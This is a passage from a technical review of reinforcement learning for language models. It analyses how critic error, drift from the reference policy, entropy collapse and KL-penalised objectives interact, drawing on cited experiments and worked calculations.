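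Maity's results show no simple link between critic error and failure. The PPO baseline had a mean value loss of 0.0059 and two sudden reward drops of more than 20%. SAFE had a mean value loss of 0.058, about ten times as high, and no such drops. An intermediate version had the highest value loss, 0.226, and two drops. The losses are not strictly comparable because SAFE changes the critic, and value loss does not show whether predictions are too high or too low. Still, a low value loss did not prevent the baseline's reward drops.

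Even an accurate critic would leave some credit misplaced. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *S2T-RLHF* that a reward model gives a single score to a whole response, which leaves it unclear which tokens earned it. They argue that dividing a noisy score among tokens can amplify the reward model's errors. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each sentence. If they are right, the advantages in RLHF can be badly distorted even when the critic predicts average reward correctly.

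### From drift to unfamiliar text

Drift affects the reward model and the critic differently, because the reward model is usually frozen while the critic keeps learning. The overoptimisation curve that Gao and colleagues measured with PPO is direct evidence that drift makes the reward model less accurate. A rule that checks answers does not lose accuracy in this way, so this link depends on the source of the reward.

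The critic trains on fresh responses from the current policy, so text far from the reference may be familiar to it, but its estimates can lag behind as the policy changes. If the expected return falls by 0.01 with every update and the critic corrects 10% of its error each time, its overestimate settles at about 0.1, or 0.2 if the return falls twice as fast. Similarly, the bound by Su and colleagues on the critic's squared error includes a term that grows with the square of the ratio of the policy's learning rate to the critic's.

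Lag makes the critic overestimate value only while expected return is falling, so policy drift could more easily worsen an existing failure through the critic than start one. Even then, at $\lambda=1$, normalising the advantages would remove the effect unless the lag varied across the response or between kinds of prompt.

Ivison and colleagues saw instability when PPO used outdated critic predictions, which suggests that it is sensitive to such delays. In their runs, however, the predictions lagged behind the critic, whereas the concern here is that the critic lags behind the policy. No published experiment appears to have tracked the critic's signed error as a policy moves away from its reference, so this link remains a hypothesis.

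### From repeated reward to lower entropy

Experiments have measured the link between reward and entropy more thoroughly than any other. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have positive advantages, and Cui and colleagues found a positive covariance between token probability and advantage throughout a GRPO run. This finding doesn't establish whether critic error adds to the effect.

The covariance formula shows how it could. If $\epsilon_a$ is the amount that critic error adds to the advantage of token $a$, a natural gradient step changes entropy by approximately

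$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log\pi_a,A_a)-\eta\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}(\log\pi_a,\epsilon_a).$$

At $\lambda=1$ the error is the same for every possible next token, so the last term is 0. At lower values of $\lambda$ the error depends on which token comes next. For example, suppose there are three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the step size is 0.5 and $\lambda=0$. If the critic overrates the state after the most likely token by 0.2, that error alone lowers entropy by about 0.03. If it instead overrates the state after the least likely token by 0.2, the error raises entropy by about 0.015.

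Critic error speeds up entropy collapse only if it tends to favour tokens that are already likely. There is no obvious reason it should. The critic is trained on more examples of what follows likely tokens, which ought to make its predictions there more accurate but not systematically higher.

Reward model errors can also raise entropy at first. In the same example, suppose the reward model mistakenly gives the least likely token a reward of 1 and the others 0. Repeated updates of the same size have this effect:

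| Updates | Probability of the overrated token | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.25 |

The policy starts exploiting the error at the first update, but entropy does not drop below its starting value until about the sixth. Monitoring only for falling entropy would miss the early part of this failure.

### From low entropy to missed alternatives

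PPO can reinforce a better response only if the policy samples it. The chance that an alternative with probability $p$ appears at least once among $n$ independent samples is $1-(1-p)^n$:

| Probability of the alternative | Seen in 16 samples | Seen in 64 samples | Samples needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 99.9% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 47% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 6.2% | 693 |
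| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 0.64% | 6,932 |

Thus, when an alternative's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, it goes from appearing in about one in seven groups of 16 to about one in 625. Larger groups help only in proportion to their size. These figures apply to a single prompt, and many prompts may offer the same kind of alternative. Because the policy uses the same weights for all of them, a success on one can make the alternative more likely on the others.

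Low entropy also makes the typical update smaller. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* cites a proof that the policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient. For a single position, the average squared length of the gradient of $\log\pi_a$ with respect to the logits is

$$1-\sum_a\pi_a^2\le1-e^{-H}.$$

The squared norm of the gradient of a sampled token's log-probability with respect to the logits averages 0.5 for two equally likely tokens and 0.02 for a 99-to-1 split. In the second case, about 99% of the average comes from the unlikely token. A narrow policy can still change quickly when it samples an unlikely token, but it rarely does.

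*EPO* (2025), which studies agents that act over several turns, describes the result as a positive feedback loop in which lower entropy reduces exploration, less exploration makes successful attempts rarer, and the lack of reward lowers entropy further. It also argues that entropy losses build up from turn to turn. If every turn lowers entropy by a further $\delta$ relative to a reference level, the gap reaches $20\delta$ at turn 20, and the gaps over all 20 turns add up to $210\delta$. This is a worst case within a proof that assumes no reward arrives before the end to correct the trend.

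In any case, the main thing left uncorrected is the policy's choice of response. PPO's critic does not compare possible next tokens, so a wrong prediction for a branch the policy never visits has no direct effect on training. On the text the policy does write, low entropy may even help the critic, because similar responses earn similar rewards. Maity's PPO baseline is consistent with this. Its value loss averaged only 0.0009 over the last 50 steps, although its KL estimate had reached 0.69. Value loss often falls during training anyway, so this result is only suggestive, but it gives little support to the idea that entropy collapse makes the critic overestimate.

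More varied samples would not correct a frozen reward model either. They could reveal a response with a higher score, but if the reward model overrates that response too, the extra exploration would only help the policy exploit the reward model's errors.

Evidence that early entropy loss harms later learning is mostly correlational. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several critic-free algorithms and finds that policies with lower entropy throughout training perform worse. It also reports that preserving entropy makes policies better at learning later tasks.

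*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a rare intervention in PPO with a critic. It applies two entropy-based clipping rules to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the GAE advantage to determine whether an update would make a token more or less likely. With the first rule, accuracy rose from 16.2% to 16.6% on AIME 2024 and from 41.0% to 46.1% on the DAPO500 benchmark. With the second rule instead, accuracy reached 17.6% and 44.5%. This suggests that controlling entropy can help PPO, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the rules also changed the critic's errors or the policy's drift.

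### When every sample earns the same reward

The most detailed study of how low entropy might remove the learning signal concerns models that had too much supervised training before reinforcement learning began. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, start from the way GRPO compares responses. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and samples $g$ independent responses with rewards of 0 or 1, the expected variance of the rewards within the group is

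$$p(1-p)\frac{g-1}{g}.$$

A group provides no learning signal when all its rewards are identical, which happens with probability $p^g+(1-p)^g$. For groups of eight, this happens more than half the time when $p$ is below 0.083.

Entropy affects $p$ on individual problems, although it does not appear in the formula. Suppose two policies both have an average accuracy of 50%, but one has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while the other always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The expected reward variance within groups of eight is 0.22 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

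Aphale and Liu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems and saved five checkpoints, after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained every checkpoint for 400 steps with a variant of GRPO, using groups of eight, no KL penalty and a reward for passing all the unit tests. They repeated this with three random seeds and evaluated the models on 40 separate problems. Here pass@1 is the average accuracy of one attempt and pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds:

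| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO | pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO | Change in pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.806 | −0.067 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.750 | −0.017 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.671 | −0.061 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.608 | −0.110 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.481 | −0.148 |

The checkpoint with the best initial accuracy had the worst peak, so choosing a starting point by pass@1 would have been a mistake. The differences are smaller in the last column, which comes from a fuller evaluation with 128 samples per problem. Final pass@10 was 0.597 for the first checkpoint and 0.553 for the last, and all five checkpoints scored lower than before GRPO.

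Aphale and Liu explain the failure as a cycle in which low entropy makes responses similar, similar responses receive identical rewards, and the gradient vanishes. In one seed of the most heavily trained checkpoint, pass@1 fell to 0.085 by step 50 and to 0.020 by step 200. By the formula, 85% of groups would have identical rewards at a pass@1 of 0.020.

A vanishing gradient can explain why such a policy struggles to recover, but not why its accuracy first fell. By the formula, 19% of groups have identical rewards at the starting accuracy of 0.187, and 49% do at 0.085. By this estimate, accuracy fell by more than half while most groups still provided a signal. The paper suggests that optimiser momentum and weight decay caused some of the later decline, but it does not test this. The policy was not completely stuck, since its pass@10 recovered from 0.176 at step 200 to 0.331 at step 400.

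The calculation also uses average accuracy on the evaluation problems, but the loss of signal depends on the policy's chance of solving each training problem. If a policy never solved half of the problems and solved the others 37.4% of the time, its average would still be 0.187, but 51% of groups would have identical rewards. The true loss of signal at the start could therefore have been much larger than the formula gives.

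In a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, entropy fell from 0.399 to 0.185 with more supervised training, but pass@1 was between 0.351 and 0.413, and all four checkpoints trained with GRPO improved slightly. The model's lowest entropy was below that of the first Qwen checkpoint, which got worse in the fuller evaluation. Initial accuracy therefore separates the two models, but no single entropy threshold does.

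Two remedies for the Qwen model failed in single-seed tests. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered the highest pass@10 from 0.527 to 0.461 for the most heavily trained checkpoint, and from 0.824 to 0.684 for the first one. Label smoothing, which spreads some of the supervised targets' probability over the whole vocabulary, raised the initial pass@1 to 0.600, but the highest pass@10 during GRPO was only 0.214. Since pass@10 cannot be lower than pass@1 on the same problems, this model must have lost most of its ability before the first evaluation at step 50. A lack of reward variance is unlikely to be the cause, because only about 2% of groups would have identical rewards at an accuracy of 0.600.

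The mechanism would take a different form in PPO with a reward model. A critic that predicts 0.8 when every response earns 1 still gives each response an advantage of 0.2, which reinforces all of them without distinguishing the better ones. Learned scores are also rarely identical. If two similar responses scored 0.701 and 0.699, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would turn that difference into advantages of +1 and −1, and the update could consist largely of the reward model's noise instead of vanishing.

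### Removing one part at a time

If all three failures were necessary parts of one loop, removing any of them should prevent the others. Several existing experiments lack one of the parts:

| Run | Critic | KL penalty | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, GRPO | None | None | Rule | Entropy fell towards zero while accuracy rose |
| Yuan and colleagues, PPO | Copied from a reward model | None | Rule | Responses became shorter and accuracy fell |
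| Yuan and colleagues, VC-PPO | Pretrained on complete returns | None | Rule | Responses stopped collapsing and accuracy rose |
| Gao and colleagues, PPO | Yes | None | Learned | Gold score rose and then fell |
| Çağatan and Akgün, KL penalty | None | Yes | Learned | Training remained stable |
| Çağatan and Akgün, entropy bonus | None | None | Learned | Drift grew and many runs overoptimised |

The GRPO runs show that entropy can collapse without critic error, since GRPO has no critic. Xu and colleagues report that entropy drops early and then declines towards zero in both PPO and GRPO, so a cause common to both algorithms is more likely than the critic. The clipping effect that Park and colleagues identified is one candidate.

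Leaving out the KL penalty is not enough to make PPO fail. VC-PPO, which mainly fixes the critic's starting point and training targets, had no KL penalty and reached 48.8% on AIME 2024, against 38.9% for GRPO, in a longer comparison with a 16,000-token context. Yuan and colleagues did not report entropy or KL from the reference for these runs, so the policy may have drifted far without harm.

The runs differ in model, task and reward as well as in which part is missing, so comparing them cannot show how much one failure contributes to another when all the parts are present. The comparison can still rule out a claim that one failure always requires another.

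### Replacing the reference with an entropy bonus

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, by Çağatan and Akgün, tests the usual account of entropy more directly. If low entropy is what lets a policy become trapped in reward model errors, then paying the policy to keep its entropy high should offer some protection. Their three Pythia models, with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, wrote summaries of up to 53 tokens, and the runs without a KL penalty used the reward

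$$R(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The added term grows when the policy writes text that it considers unlikely. With $\alpha=0.1$, a response whose tokens each have probability 0.5 earns a bonus of 0.07, and one whose tokens each have probability 0.1 earns 0.23. Dividing by length removes the incentive to collect a larger bonus by writing more.

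The runs with a KL penalty used the same optimiser and included the penalty in the reward, with a coefficient of 0.05. Çağatan and Akgün tried entropy coefficients from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged the resulting summaries against reference summaries. Training made four passes over each batch of 64 responses, in groups of 16, so clipping could take effect. The clipping range was normally 20%.

At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the runs with an entropy bonus quickly overoptimised at every coefficient, while the KL-penalised runs remained stable at all three model sizes. At $10^{-7}$, the smallest and largest models trained stably with the bonus. For the smallest, a coefficient of 0 worked about as well, which suggests that the low learning rate kept training stable. The middle model, with 2.8 billion parameters, overoptimised at every coefficient, even with a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$,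 and never did better than the supervised model it started from.

The drift between successive policies also grew in entropy runs that looked healthy at first. Narrowing the clipping range to 0.0001 did not stop this growing drift in the 2.8-billion-parameter model, even though clipping at that setting removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.5 to above 0.50005.

Contrary to the usual account, the entropy bonus in the smallest model shrank during stable runs and grew during overoptimised ones. Overoptimisation can therefore occur without low entropy, and a policy's outputs can stay varied while their quality gets worse. Moalla and colleagues' game-playing agents likewise ended with high entropy after their policies collapsed.

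With the sign of the bonus reversed, so that the reward favoured low entropy, the smallest model trained stably at $10^{-6}$ with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.1. At 0.05, its summaries were about as good as with a KL penalty. No coefficient produced a stable improvement in the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Small coefficients stalled learning, and coefficients of 0.1 or more eventually led to overoptimisation.

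These results do not show that high entropy causes overoptimisation in ordinary RLHF. The bonus directly rewarded the policy for unlikely text, so entropy rose partly because of the bonus itself. The comparison with the KL penalty is also less even than it looks, because only the entropy term is divided by response length. For a 50-token summary, a coefficient of 0.05 multiplies the response's log probability by 0.05 in the KL penalty but by 0.001 in the entropy bonus. Çağatan and Akgün call their account of the mechanism correlational.

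### Measuring all three in one run

The evidence fits several loosely connected problems better than one closed loop. Experiments on language models have shown that critic error can change a policy's behaviour, that updates on likely tokens with positive advantages lower entropy, and that optimising a learned reward can reduce true quality when the policy is far from the reference. The strength of the other connections depends on the setting. Critic error biases the expected update mainly when $\lambda$ is below 1, drift makes the reward unreliable mainly when the reward comes from a model, and low entropy removes the learning signal completely only when a group's rewards can be identical. No one has yet directly measured whether drift or low entropy causes the critic to overestimate, which is the step that would close the loop.

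PPO logs that plot value loss, KL and entropy together cannot show how the three failures feed one another, because value loss doesn't distinguish overestimation from underestimation, and curves that move together don't show which moved first. A better experiment would train a policy with PPO against a learned reward model and use a separate gold model to score true quality, as Gao and colleagues did. At regular checkpoints, it would stop each of 64 responses at five evenly spaced points and sample 32 continuations from each point. The critic's signed error would be its prediction minus the average return of those continuations, including the remaining KL penalty. The experiment would also measure entropy and the KL between the policy and the reference, in both directions, at each checkpoint.

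Each checkpoint would need 10,240 continuations. If individual returns have a standard deviation of 1, sampling adds an uncertainty of only about 0.01 to the average error. If continuations average half the length of a full response, ten checkpoints would require about as much text as 51,200 full responses. A run like those of Ivison and colleagues, with 900 steps of 64 responses, generates 57,600, so the experiment would roughly double the amount of text generated. That takes a lot of extra compute but is feasible for a small model.

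The experiment would also need interventions to show what causes what. Several identical copies of the policy, critic and optimiser could continue training from one checkpoint. One copy would train unchanged. Another would have a known error added to the critic's predictions, varying along the response so that normalisation could not remove it. A third would hold the KL from the reference near its current level, and a fourth would do the same for entropy. If the loop is real, the added critic error should increase drift and lower entropy over the next hundred or so updates, and holding either KL or entropy steady should reduce the critic's later overestimation. Repeating the branches from several checkpoints and seeds would show whether the effects exceed ordinary variation between runs and whether they appear only late in training.

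## Why the KL-penalised objective still permits collapse

The policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised objective can still put nearly all its probability on one response. Many developers rely on the KL penalty to limit drift, and some also expect it to preserve entropy, which it does not guarantee. Real implementations have the further problems that they estimate the penalty from samples and stop well short of an exact optimum.

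### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, write $r(y)$ for the reward of a complete response $y$. The penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Now define a distribution that multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

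Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

The constant $Z$ cancels when we compare two responses:

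$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference and their rewards differ by 0.1. The optimal policy then prefers the higher-scoring one by these odds:

| β | Odds under the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 : 1 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 : 1 |
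| 0.01 | 22,000 : 1 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ : 1 |

If the two responses are equally good and the 0.1 difference in reward is a reward model error, then at $\beta=0.01$ the policy almost always produces the one of the two that the error favours.

For a reward model trained on pairs, a score difference of 0.1 is very small, corresponding to a prediction that people would prefer the first response 52.5% of the time. At $\beta=1$ the optimal odds equal the predicted odds of preference, and a smaller $\beta$ raises the predicted odds to the power $1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.05$, the coefficient Ivison and colleagues used, a predicted preference of 73% would become odds of more than 400 million to 1, assuming nobody rescales the scores.

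A low reference probability gives limited protection against a response that the reward model overscores. Suppose, as before, that the reference generates a response once in a thousand samples, the reward model wrongly scores it 1, and every other response scores 0. The optimal policy generates that response 0.3% of the time at $\beta=1$, half the time at about $\beta=0.145$, and 96% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

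### How common settings specify a narrow target

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the odds formula to ask whether the optimum itself is diverse. They apply a demanding standard, that every high-reward response must have a high probability, and show that common settings fail it in two ways.

When rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, the optimal policy makes the highest-reward answer vastly more likely than the others, as in the table. When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor in their odds is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds for any $\beta$. If those odds are 15 to 1 between two correct answers, they stay 15 to 1. Lowering $\beta$ therefore makes incorrect answers rarer without improving the less likely correct answer's odds against the other.

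Between these cases, $\beta$ determines how much extra reward makes up for a lower reference probability. In one of their examples, two groups of responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log reference probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. Responses from the two groups are equally likely under the optimal policy when $\beta$ is about 0.132, which is the reward gap of 0.25 divided by the log-probability gap of 1.90. The optimal policy produces both groups often only when $\beta$ is near this value. At higher values it mostly produces the responses with higher reference probability, and at lower values it mostly produces those with higher reward.

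People often blame narrowing on the direction of the penalty, since a distribution fitted by reverse KL tends to settle on one peak of its target. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is a property of restricted models, such as a single bell curve fitted to a target with two peaks. A flexible model can match the whole target in either direction. Changing the penalty to forward KL also changes the target itself, to

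$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The forward KL penalty still favours the highest reward, but much less steeply than reverse KL. For two responses with equal reference probability and a reward gap of 0.1, solving for $\Lambda$ gives odds of about 20 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$, compared with 22,000 to 1 under reverse KL. At $\beta=0.001$ the odds are about 200 to 1, compared with $10^{43}$ to 1. According to the abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2026, both directions tend to concentrate the target on a single high-reward region. Both do so in these examples, but the difference in degree matters, because at 20 to 1 a policy would still sample the lower-reward response about once in 21 draws.

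Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that the optimum treats all good responses alike. It picks the good response $z$ with the highest reference probability and gives every other response above a reward threshold

$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

In the formula for the optimum, the added term cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every response above the threshold is equally likely. At $\beta=0.01$, a bonus of only 0.027 cancels reference odds of 15 to 1.

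GX-Chen and colleagues also tried MARA with a learned reward, training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on open-ended chat prompts without a critic. A second reward model, not used in training, scored the MARA responses at 1.45 with a reverse KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward one, compared with 1.28 for the same kind of algorithm without MARA (standard errors were about 0.1). The MARA responses varied more in wording, but their semantic diversity was about the same as in ordinary training and remained below that of the original model.

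MARA also depends heavily on the threshold being right. It gives the highest rewards to responses that score well and are unlikely under the reference, which are also the responses a flawed reward model is most likely to overrate. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the overrated response would be as probable as any good response above the threshold.

### When training narrows more than the optimum

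A policy that keeps the reference's relative probabilities among equally good answers has failed to broaden, but it has not collapsed. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, treats the same outcome as the ideal. With rewards of 0 or 1, the optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model as $\beta$ shrinks. The filtered model is the reference policy with its incorrect responses removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. It has the lowest reverse KL from the reference of all distributions that are always correct. If the reference is correct with probability $A$, that KL is $-\log A$, or 1.05 when $A$ is 0.35.

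Actual training can do much worse than this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. Across a range of KL coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often. The optimum for the ordinary runs keeps the base model's odds, so unless those odds were already extreme, something in the training process must have contributed to the complete collapse.

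Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose one mechanism. They assume a separate logit for every outcome and continuous gradient ascent on expected reward. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $A_i$ its advantage, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_iA_i-p_jA_j.$$

When two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more likely one grows faster because its update is multiplied by its own probability. Suppose two correct answers start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and wrong answers share the other 0.5. Integrating the equation shows that the ratio of the correct answers' probabilities rises from 1.5 to about 2.2 when accuracy reaches 90%, and to 4.8 at 99%.

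Sinha and colleagues go too far in concluding that collapse is inevitable whatever the optimisation algorithm or regularisation. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are 0 and the odds do not change. A natural gradient step removes the factor $p_i$, so it would leave the odds in the example at 1.5. The optimum of the KL-penalised objective has the reference policy's odds, so training for long enough under the same assumptions would restore them.

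One remedy for collapse is inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its frequency among the sampled responses. The resulting policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, despite an entropy bonus. The scaled version covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003.

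The method must recognise when two responses have the same outcome. This is easy when outcomes are grid positions or final answers, but 16 open-ended responses are usually all different. Scaling then multiplies every reward by 16, which changes nothing. The target also requires rewards with a meaningful zero, and a reward model trained on comparisons does not provide one.

Dymetman describes another way for a policy to miss the optimum, which is that the network may be unable to represent it. He tests this on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match, but the policy chooses the last token by looking only at the middle one. It therefore cannot represent the filtered model, which has nine correct sequences and an entropy of about 2.0. He computed every quantity exactly, so sampling noise played no part:

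| β | Entropy of the trained policy | Most likely sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 97% |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 99.6% |

Weakening the penalty narrowed the policy, although it should have brought the policy closer to the filtered model. Dymetman attributes this to the restriction on the policy, since a network can memorise one correct sequence more easily than it can coordinate its choices across many correct ones.

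But the restriction cannot explain the whole collapse. A policy of this type could copy the previous token each time and produce three sequences, all of them correct. Its KL would be lower than that of a policy producing only one sequence, so its objective would be higher. The final narrowing to a single sequence therefore probably comes from gradient ascent settling on an inferior solution, a separate problem that Dymetman acknowledges but does not analyse.

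*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes collapse to reverse KL's tendency to settle on one peak, and adds a loss that matches the policy's distribution over sampled responses to one based on their rewards. Covering more of the target can reduce accuracy when the model is limited. In Dymetman's example, the policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model was correct only 39% of the time.

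### The cost of narrowing

Even where the penalty opposes collapse, it is weak. Suppose the reference gives ten answers a probability of 0.1 each, and the policy gives one of them 0.999 and splits the rest evenly. The reverse KL is 2.29 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), close to its maximum of $\log 10$, or 2.30, while the forward KL is 5.89. At $\beta=0.01$, the penalty for almost eliminating nine of the ten answers is 0.023 reward units for the whole response.

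If all ten answers receive the same reward, the exact optimum still avoids this penalty by keeping them equally likely. But at $\beta=0.01$, if one answer's reward is just 0.091 higher than that of the other nine, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.999.

The pull back towards the reference also weakens as the policy narrows. Differentiating the penalty term gives the force on each answer's logit:

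$$-\beta\,\pi_a\left(\log\frac{\pi_a}{\pi_{\text{ref},a}}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right).$$

When each of the nine neglected answers has probability 0.01, the gradient raising its logit is $0.041\beta$. When the favoured answer reaches 0.999, that gradient has fallen to $0.001\beta$. An exact optimiser with unlimited time would still recover the lost answers, but a real run could easily end first, or larger and noisier updates could drown out the gradient.

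The KL penalty for a collapse also depends on how many tokens the collapse changes, and writing the same final answer every time changes only a few. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers training without known solutions, where the policy is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own samples and can therefore succeed by always giving the same answer. The paper proves that if the policy has to change a fixed share of its reasoning tokens to force agreement, the KL grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning. Its method excludes the answer tokens from both the reward gradient and the KL term, so that the policy can improve only through its reasoning.

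The paper concludes that a KL penalty that grows with length prevents collapse, but such a penalty may still be small. If 500 tokens each add 0.1 nats, the total is 50 nats, which at $\beta=0.001$ gives a penalty of only 0.05 reward units.

### A test of stronger penalties

*ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a stronger penalty prevents late decline. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on maths problems using DAPO, with a verifiable reward and no critic or reward model. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at step 140 and then fell. A flawed proxy reward does not explain the gap, because the same kind of rule checked answers in training and evaluation. The policy was learning patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones.

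Training was then restarted from the best checkpoint, with an added reverse KL penalty that used this checkpoint as the new reference. Using the original base model as the reference led to rapid deterioration.

Without a penalty, accuracy declined immediately. With coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, it improved briefly before declining. A coefficient of 1.0 prevented the decline but also stopped the policy from improving. A second KL estimator gave the same pattern. *Anchored Policy Optimization* attributes this sort of stagnation to the penalty pulling the policy towards the reference's full distribution, while learning to be correct requires sharpening that distribution.

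After 100 further steps, Huang, Wu and colleagues measured the KL in both directions. Raising the coefficient reduced the reverse KL sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. We would expect this if the policy had stopped producing some of the reference's responses but still produced text that is likely under the reference. It does not prove that losing those responses reduced accuracy, because overfitting to the training problems could have caused both.

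Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had earlier found the same dilemma in PPO with a critic and a learned reward, using a much smaller model. In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to combine three or four numbers into a target value. With the true reward, PPO kept improving. With a reward model and no KL penalty, accuracy rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level. They report that a strong penalty impeded learning and a weak one let performance drop. They instead restricted the policy to tokens that were likely under the reference model.

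### Training on the reference's correct responses

The ARMOR method replaces the KL penalty with samples from the reference policy. For each problem, it draws up to four responses from the reference policy, keeps a correct one and adds it to the group of responses from the current policy. It leaves out problems where the reference policy produces no correct response or where all the current policy's responses earn the same reward.

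These added responses, called anchors, matter most where the policy has become worse. In a group of 16, GRPO's formula gives the anchor an advantage of 1.73 when four responses are correct, including the anchor, but only 0.26 when 15 are correct. The anchors are also samples from Dymetman's filtered model, since they come from the reference and have passed the check. Making them more likely pushes the policy in a direction that lowers the forward KL from that model, which an ordinary reverse KL penalty does not do directly.

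ARMOR also changes the clipped ratio, replacing both the current and the old policy with mixtures that include a small share of the reference:

$$\rho^{\text{mix}}_t=\frac{\alpha\pi_\theta+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\alpha\pi_{\text{old}}+(1-\alpha)\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

This loosens the limit for tokens that the reference favours. Suppose a token has probability 0.01 under the old policy and 0.5 under the reference. With $\alpha=0.9375$, the value used for the 7-billion-parameter model, and an upper limit of 28%, its probability can rise to about 0.022 instead of 0.0128 before clipping takes effect.

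Huang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the best checkpoints of three runs. One of them used QAE, a variant that compares each reward with a quantile of the group instead of its mean. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the other figures are averages over three mathematics benchmarks:

| Original run | Accuracy, before → after (%) | pass@16, before → after (%) | GPQA, before → after (%) |
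|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO | 40.6 → 45.8 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 38.3 → 42.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, QAE | 43.1 → 44.8 | 56.8 → 56.8 | 40.8 → 39.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, DAPO | 45.6 → 54.3 | 70.6 → 72.2 | 49.9 → 56.3 |

Pass@16 rose much less than accuracy, so most of the gain came from solving problems more reliably rather than solving a wider range of them. The results may be slightly inflated because checkpoints were chosen by their scores on AIME 2024, one of the three benchmarks in the averages.

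With the mixed ratio alone, accuracy on AIME 2024 climbed from a peak of 37% to over 40% before collapsing, while training with anchors and an ordinary ratio stayed stable at a lower level. The method also worked when started from a checkpoint that had already declined, though final accuracy was lower than when it started from the best checkpoint.

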